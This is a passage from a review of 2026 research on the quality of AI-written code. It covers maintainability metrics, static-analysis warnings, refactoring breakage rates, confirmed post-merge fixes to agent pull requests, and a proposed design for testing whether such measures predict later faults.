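Many studies of AI-written code therefore count warnings instead of confirmed defects. The warnings come from static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. A tool might flag an unused parameter in a correct duration parser, but it would probably miss the scanning version's error on "-5m". Complexity metrics and warnings are both computed from the code's text, so a correlation between them is little evidence of how the software behaves.

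### Compact functions and the Maintainability Index

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three AI models each wrote from the function's description, name and parameters. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). The models wrote single functions without seeing the rest of the project or running any code, so the results don't describe agents' work on repositories.

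The AI versions scored better on the Maintainability Index in all three languages:

| Language | Average lines, human → AI | Average index, human → AI | Gain | Gain expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 → 6.6 | 60.6 → 68.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Java | 14.1 → 7.8 | 59.8 → 66.7 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| C | 26.4 → 11.4 | 52.1 → 62.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

The last column shows the index's length term, calculated from the average lengths. On this rough estimate, length alone accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. Improta and colleagues also attribute the gain to compact code rather than better engineering. They think the code was shorter because the models left out error handling, edge cases and input checks, though they ran no tests to confirm this. If they are right, the models scored higher on the index for leaving out necessary code.

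The researchers then ran a static analysis tool for each language and counted the warnings as defects. A single rule can change whether human or model code looks worse. In Python, human code had 429,247 warnings and DeepSeek's had 319,643. But 202,259 of the human warnings were for using parts of a class marked as internal, and open-source projects often use such parts on purpose. Without that rule, human code has about 227,000 warnings, far fewer than DeepSeek's.

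Complexity predicted warnings much less well after the researchers controlled for code length. In human-written Java, the rank correlation with the number of warnings weakened from about 0.49 to 0.13 for cyclomatic complexity, and from −0.51 to −0.01 for the Maintainability Index. For security warnings, no metric had an adjusted correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language, for human or AI code.

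Some of the remaining correlation is circular, because some of the warnings are themselves about complexity. The Java tool's rules against high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity produced about 14% of the warnings on human code. In C, functions with more parameters had more interface warnings, mostly because one rule flags neighbouring parameters of the same type, which a function with one parameter can't have.

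The relationship between a function's predictability and its warnings was reversed in some AI-written code. The researchers measured how well a statistical model trained on other code by the same author could predict each function's structure. Unusual human code had slightly more warnings, as earlier research would suggest. In Python, however, DeepSeek's and Qwen's most predictable functions had more warnings, because both models kept repeating the same flawed boilerplate. A threshold set on human code could therefore direct reviewers to the wrong AI-written functions.

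### CodeHealth and the risk of breaking existing code

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) used test failures as its outcome, which are much stronger evidence of a fault than warnings. The researchers took 5,000 correct Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long and with at least one structural problem. Half were "healthy", with a CodeHealth score of at least 9 out of 10, and half scored lower. Each model had one attempt to refactor a solution, meaning to improve its structure without changing its behaviour. The researchers counted a refactoring as broken if any test failed afterwards.

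| Model or agent | Broken, healthy code | Broken, less healthy code | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.9% | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 35.9% | 47.0% | 0.76 (0.71–0.82) |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) |
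| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |

The five smaller models broke healthy code 15% to 31% less often than less healthy code. The differences for Sonnet and Claude Code were not statistically significant, but the researchers gave these two only 1,000 solutions. Claude Code broke 19 healthy solutions and 26 less healthy ones. Confirming a difference that small would take about 3,500 solutions in each group, so the result doesn't show that CodeHealth stops mattering for stronger agents. Claude Code also made less risky changes. In most cases it mainly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which left the CodeHealth score unchanged.

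CodeHealth only weakly predicted whether refactoring would break an individual file. The researchers built decision trees from CodeHealth, length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the code. Given one broken and one intact refactoring, the trees would rank the broken one as riskier only 54% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a separate regression that accounted for length and perplexity, an increase of one standard deviation in CodeHealth (about 0.65 points) raised the odds of an intact result by 22% to 42%.

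Borg and colleagues write that CodeHealth carried about 3 to 10 times as much predictive information as perplexity or length, but the importance scores in their table are only 1.4 to 7.3 times those for perplexity. Borg and Tornhill, who also wrote *Code Red*, work for the company that sells CodeHealth. The study also didn't control for the difficulty of the contest problems, and harder problems could lead to both messier code and riskier refactoring.

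Even a strong result would not show whether CodeHealth predicts defects in agents' code, because the scores describe the code that the models received. They could help a team decide which files to give to an agent. To test whether the score predicts defects, researchers would have to score the agent's output and then look for faults in it. Borg and colleagues report changes in CodeHealth only for refactorings that passed the tests, so their results can't show whether a drop in the score went with broken behaviour. The link between the inherited code's score and agents' failures may also be weaker on real projects, since no static metric of the inherited code helped predict later failures in CodeThread.

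### Finding AI-written code in real projects

Field studies follow code that projects have merged, but researchers first have to identify which code came from an AI system. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched the version histories of GitHub projects for the account names, email addresses and "co-authored by" lines that coding tools leave behind. In a sample of 100 commits, all 99 that they could check were correctly attributed. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents.

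*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for comments in which programmers say that an AI tool wrote the code, and matched each comment to a function or file. In a manual check, the matches were correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of agents anywhere in a project, such as configuration files, and then measured the whole project, including everything people had written.

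All of these methods miss AI code that leaves no trace of AI use. Other studies may count some of this code as human-written in their comparisons, which would make human and AI code look more alike than they are.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits | New warnings, and whether they were still there later | None |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 1,210 merged bug fixes | New warnings in the merged code | None |
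| Mao and colleagues | 42,792 functions and 9,843 files | More than 50 code metrics, and the stability of commits | Human code of similar size from the same projects |
| Marchezan and colleagues | 50 projects | Warnings and complexity per function | The same projects in 2021 and 2024 |

### What the warnings show

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 new warnings. Of these, 89.3% concerned code smells (signs of poor maintainability, such as unused variables), 6.0% concerned correctness, and 4.7% concerned security. In a manual check, about 86% of the warnings pointed to a real issue, but a real issue, such as an unused variable, doesn't necessarily make the program behave wrongly.

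Some of the warnings did identify defects. In the Firecrawl project, the agent Devin passed an undefined variable called `cache`, so the function would crash whenever that line ran. A maintainer removed the variable 42 days later.

Warning counts can exaggerate the number of mistakes, however. The 28,931 correctness warnings came from only 1,650 commits, about 18 per commit, perhaps because one missing definition can trigger a warning wherever the code uses the name.

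Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The other 77.3% may have been repaired, or may have disappeared when someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. A warning that remains may be harmless, which could be why nobody removed it. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748) but added more correctness and security problems than they fixed. Without comparable human commits, these figures can't show whether agents leave more problems behind than people do.

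"Post-merge" in the subtitle of *Beyond Bug Fixes* refers to the code at the time of the merge, not to what happened afterwards. Cynthia and colleagues ran the analysis tool SonarQube before and after each merge. Fixes by the agent Cursor added an average of 8.3 warnings each, while those by OpenAI Codex added 0.5. But one pull request produced 233 of Cursor's 331 warnings, and the agents did not differ significantly in warnings per changed line. Patch length can therefore distort comparisons between agents, as it does comparisons between files. Across all agents, SonarQube labelled 48 warnings as bugs. About half of these were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which usually crash in Python if they run.

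Marchezan and colleagues found 7.3% fewer code smells per function and 11.0% less estimated repair work in 2026 than in 2021. SonarQube's count of bugs per function did not change significantly. Agents may have had little effect on these results, because the projects had five more years to mature, people wrote an unknown share of the code, and the study has no comparison group of projects that didn't use agents.

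Mao and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They matched each piece of AI code with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. Code metrics differed only slightly between the two, much less than in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that developers use AI carefully in real projects, so the result may reflect the developers' choices as much as the models' abilities.

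These studies measure how many warnings AI-written code has. They don't test whether code with more warnings goes on to cause more faults.

### Which merged changes needed a fix

Repairs are better evidence of defects. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collects commits in which programmers explicitly attribute a problem to AI-generated code. This method finds real cases but can't give a fault rate, since most programmers don't record who or what wrote the code they are fixing.

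Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked directly for repairs. They followed each merged pull request in popular AIDev projects for 30 days. They counted a later pull request as a candidate fix if it was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files, excluding boilerplate such as changelogs. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs of original pull requests and candidate fixes, and an LLM judge then decided whether each of the other 4,716 candidates repaired the original change. A manual check of 60 fixes that the judge had confirmed found that 54 were real.

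Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Counting every candidate would have overstated the rate of confirmed fixes about fivefold.

Over a period when the two groups could be compared, 3.68% of agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix, against 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The comparison doesn't control for the size or type of change. Working habits could also explain part of the difference, because 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change. Someone working with an agent may merge a draft quickly and have the agent correct it in a second pull request, while a person working alone would revise the draft before merging it. The data end in July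 2025, so they don't cover current agents.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) seems to show the opposite. For each bug fix by a person, it looks at the previous commit to the same file. If agents' commits caused their share of the bugs, they should make up about the same share of these previous commits as of all commits in the project. Claude Code's commits appeared 0.33 times as often as expected, OpenHands's 0.38 times and Aider's 0.56 times.

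This method counts only fixes by people, but agents repair many of their own mistakes. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people wrote 27.4% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89.1% of the fixes to human changes. If agents and people caused bugs at the same rate, the method would give a ratio of about 27.4 / 89.1 = 0.31, provided that agents made only a small share of the commits. The observed ratios are all higher. The two studies cover different agents and projects, so this check is rough, but it shows that a ratio below 1 is not good evidence that agents cause fewer bugs.

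Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also tested whether information available at merge time predicted a later fix. They compared agent pull requests within the same project and controlled for the number of files changed. Having ten times as many commits in a pull request was associated with 6.1 times the odds of a confirmed fix, which corresponds to roughly 70% higher odds for twice as many commits. More review comments were also associated with more fixes, but review time was not a significant predictor.

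The link with review comments reversed when the researchers pooled all the projects. Pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer comments, perhaps because projects that review lightly also merge more faults. A study that ignores differences between projects could therefore find the opposite of the relationship that holds within individual projects.

The number of commits measures how much work a change took, not how good the code was. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mention one study, by Rahman and Shihab, whose model used the changed code itself to predict whether someone would modify it later. Given one change that was later modified and one that wasn't, the model ranked the modified one higher 67.1% of the time. But people modify code for many reasons besides faults, so this study didn't test defect prediction either.

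### A planned study of technical debt

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the results. The researchers will compare agents with developers on the same tasks, using a dataset of 450 mature open-source projects with about 628,000 issues. They will restore each project to its state before a fix and have agents running on GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 write their own fixes. They will then compare the agents' and developers' versions on measures such as complexity, duplication and CodeHealth, and examine whether technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) grows faster across releases with agents' code.

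The study gives agents and developers the same tasks, which avoids a problem that affects the field studies. All the human fixes date from before 2021, which keeps AI-written code out of the human group, but the models may have seen those fixes in training. The outcomes are also static metrics, so the study could show that agents' code scores worse, but not that worse scores lead to more defects.

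### How to test the measures against later faults

None of these field studies scored agents' patches on maintainer acceptance, held-out tests or signs of shortcuts and then followed the same patches to see which ones failed. Such a study could start with patches merged at least a year ago. Researchers would restore each project to its state at the merge and score the patch using only what existed then. If they scored new patches instead, they would have to keep the results secret from the developers, who would otherwise fix the faults the scoring revealed.

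A model used to judge old patches might have memorized the later fixes from its training data. Using private projects, or patches newer than the judge's training data, would avoid this.

Each measure would need adapting. Every merged patch has already passed review, so acceptance can't distinguish one from another. Other maintainers would have to review the patches again without knowing what happened to them. Their verdicts would probably vary, since METR's maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had merged. Real tasks also have no hidden test suite or reference patch, so someone would have to write new tests from the original request, as TestJack's auditors do.

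A study of whether the measures predict defects should count confirmed faults as its outcome. Reviewers who don't know the scores would trace later fixes back to the patch and, where possible, confirm each fault with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Thirty days of follow-up is too short, since the Firecrawl fix came after 42 days. Faults are also found more often in heavily used code, so the researchers should test a random sample of the patches with no later fixes.

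A regression could then separate the effect of a score from that of size and task:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α*ᵣ* + β*s* + γ log *L* + δ*ₜ* + θ*c*,

where *p* is the probability of a confirmed fault within a year, *s* the score, *L* the number of lines changed, and *c* how often the affected files had changed recently. The terms α*ᵣ* and δ*ₜ* allow for differences between projects and between types of task. To be useful, the score would have to improve predictions in projects that the researchers didn't use to fit the model, compared with a model that has only the other terms.

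Faults are rare enough that the study would have to be large. Suppose 4% of patches with good scores and 6% of patches with bad scores develop a fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

patches, or about 3,700 in total. Auditing all of them at TestJack's price of about $9 per patch would cost around $33,000.

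Maintainers could not review all 3,700 patches, but they wouldn't need to. About 185 would develop a fault. Reviewing those and four times as many randomly chosen others, about 930 patches in all, would keep roughly four-fifths of the statistical information from a full review.

Shortcuts would be harder to study. If 4% of the patches contained one, that would be about 150 patches, and at the average rate about seven of them would develop a fault. If shortcuts raised the fault rate by half, there would be about 11 faults instead of seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need many more patches, or would have to select ones suspected of containing shortcuts.

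Researchers could already test the measures that are easiest to compute. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues have released their data, which include 203 agent pull requests with a confirmed fix and about 4,300 without one. Researchers could measure complexity, duplication and warnings for each pull request and check whether any of these predicts fixes better than the number of changed lines does.

A measure that predicts faults well may still not help prevent them. A low score could just be a sign that the task was difficult, in which case improving the score would prevent few faults. To test this, a team could randomly choose half of its low-scoring patches, have an agent revise them until the score improved, and merge the rest unchanged. If the measure reflects a cause of faults, the revised patches should need fewer repairs than the others over the following months.
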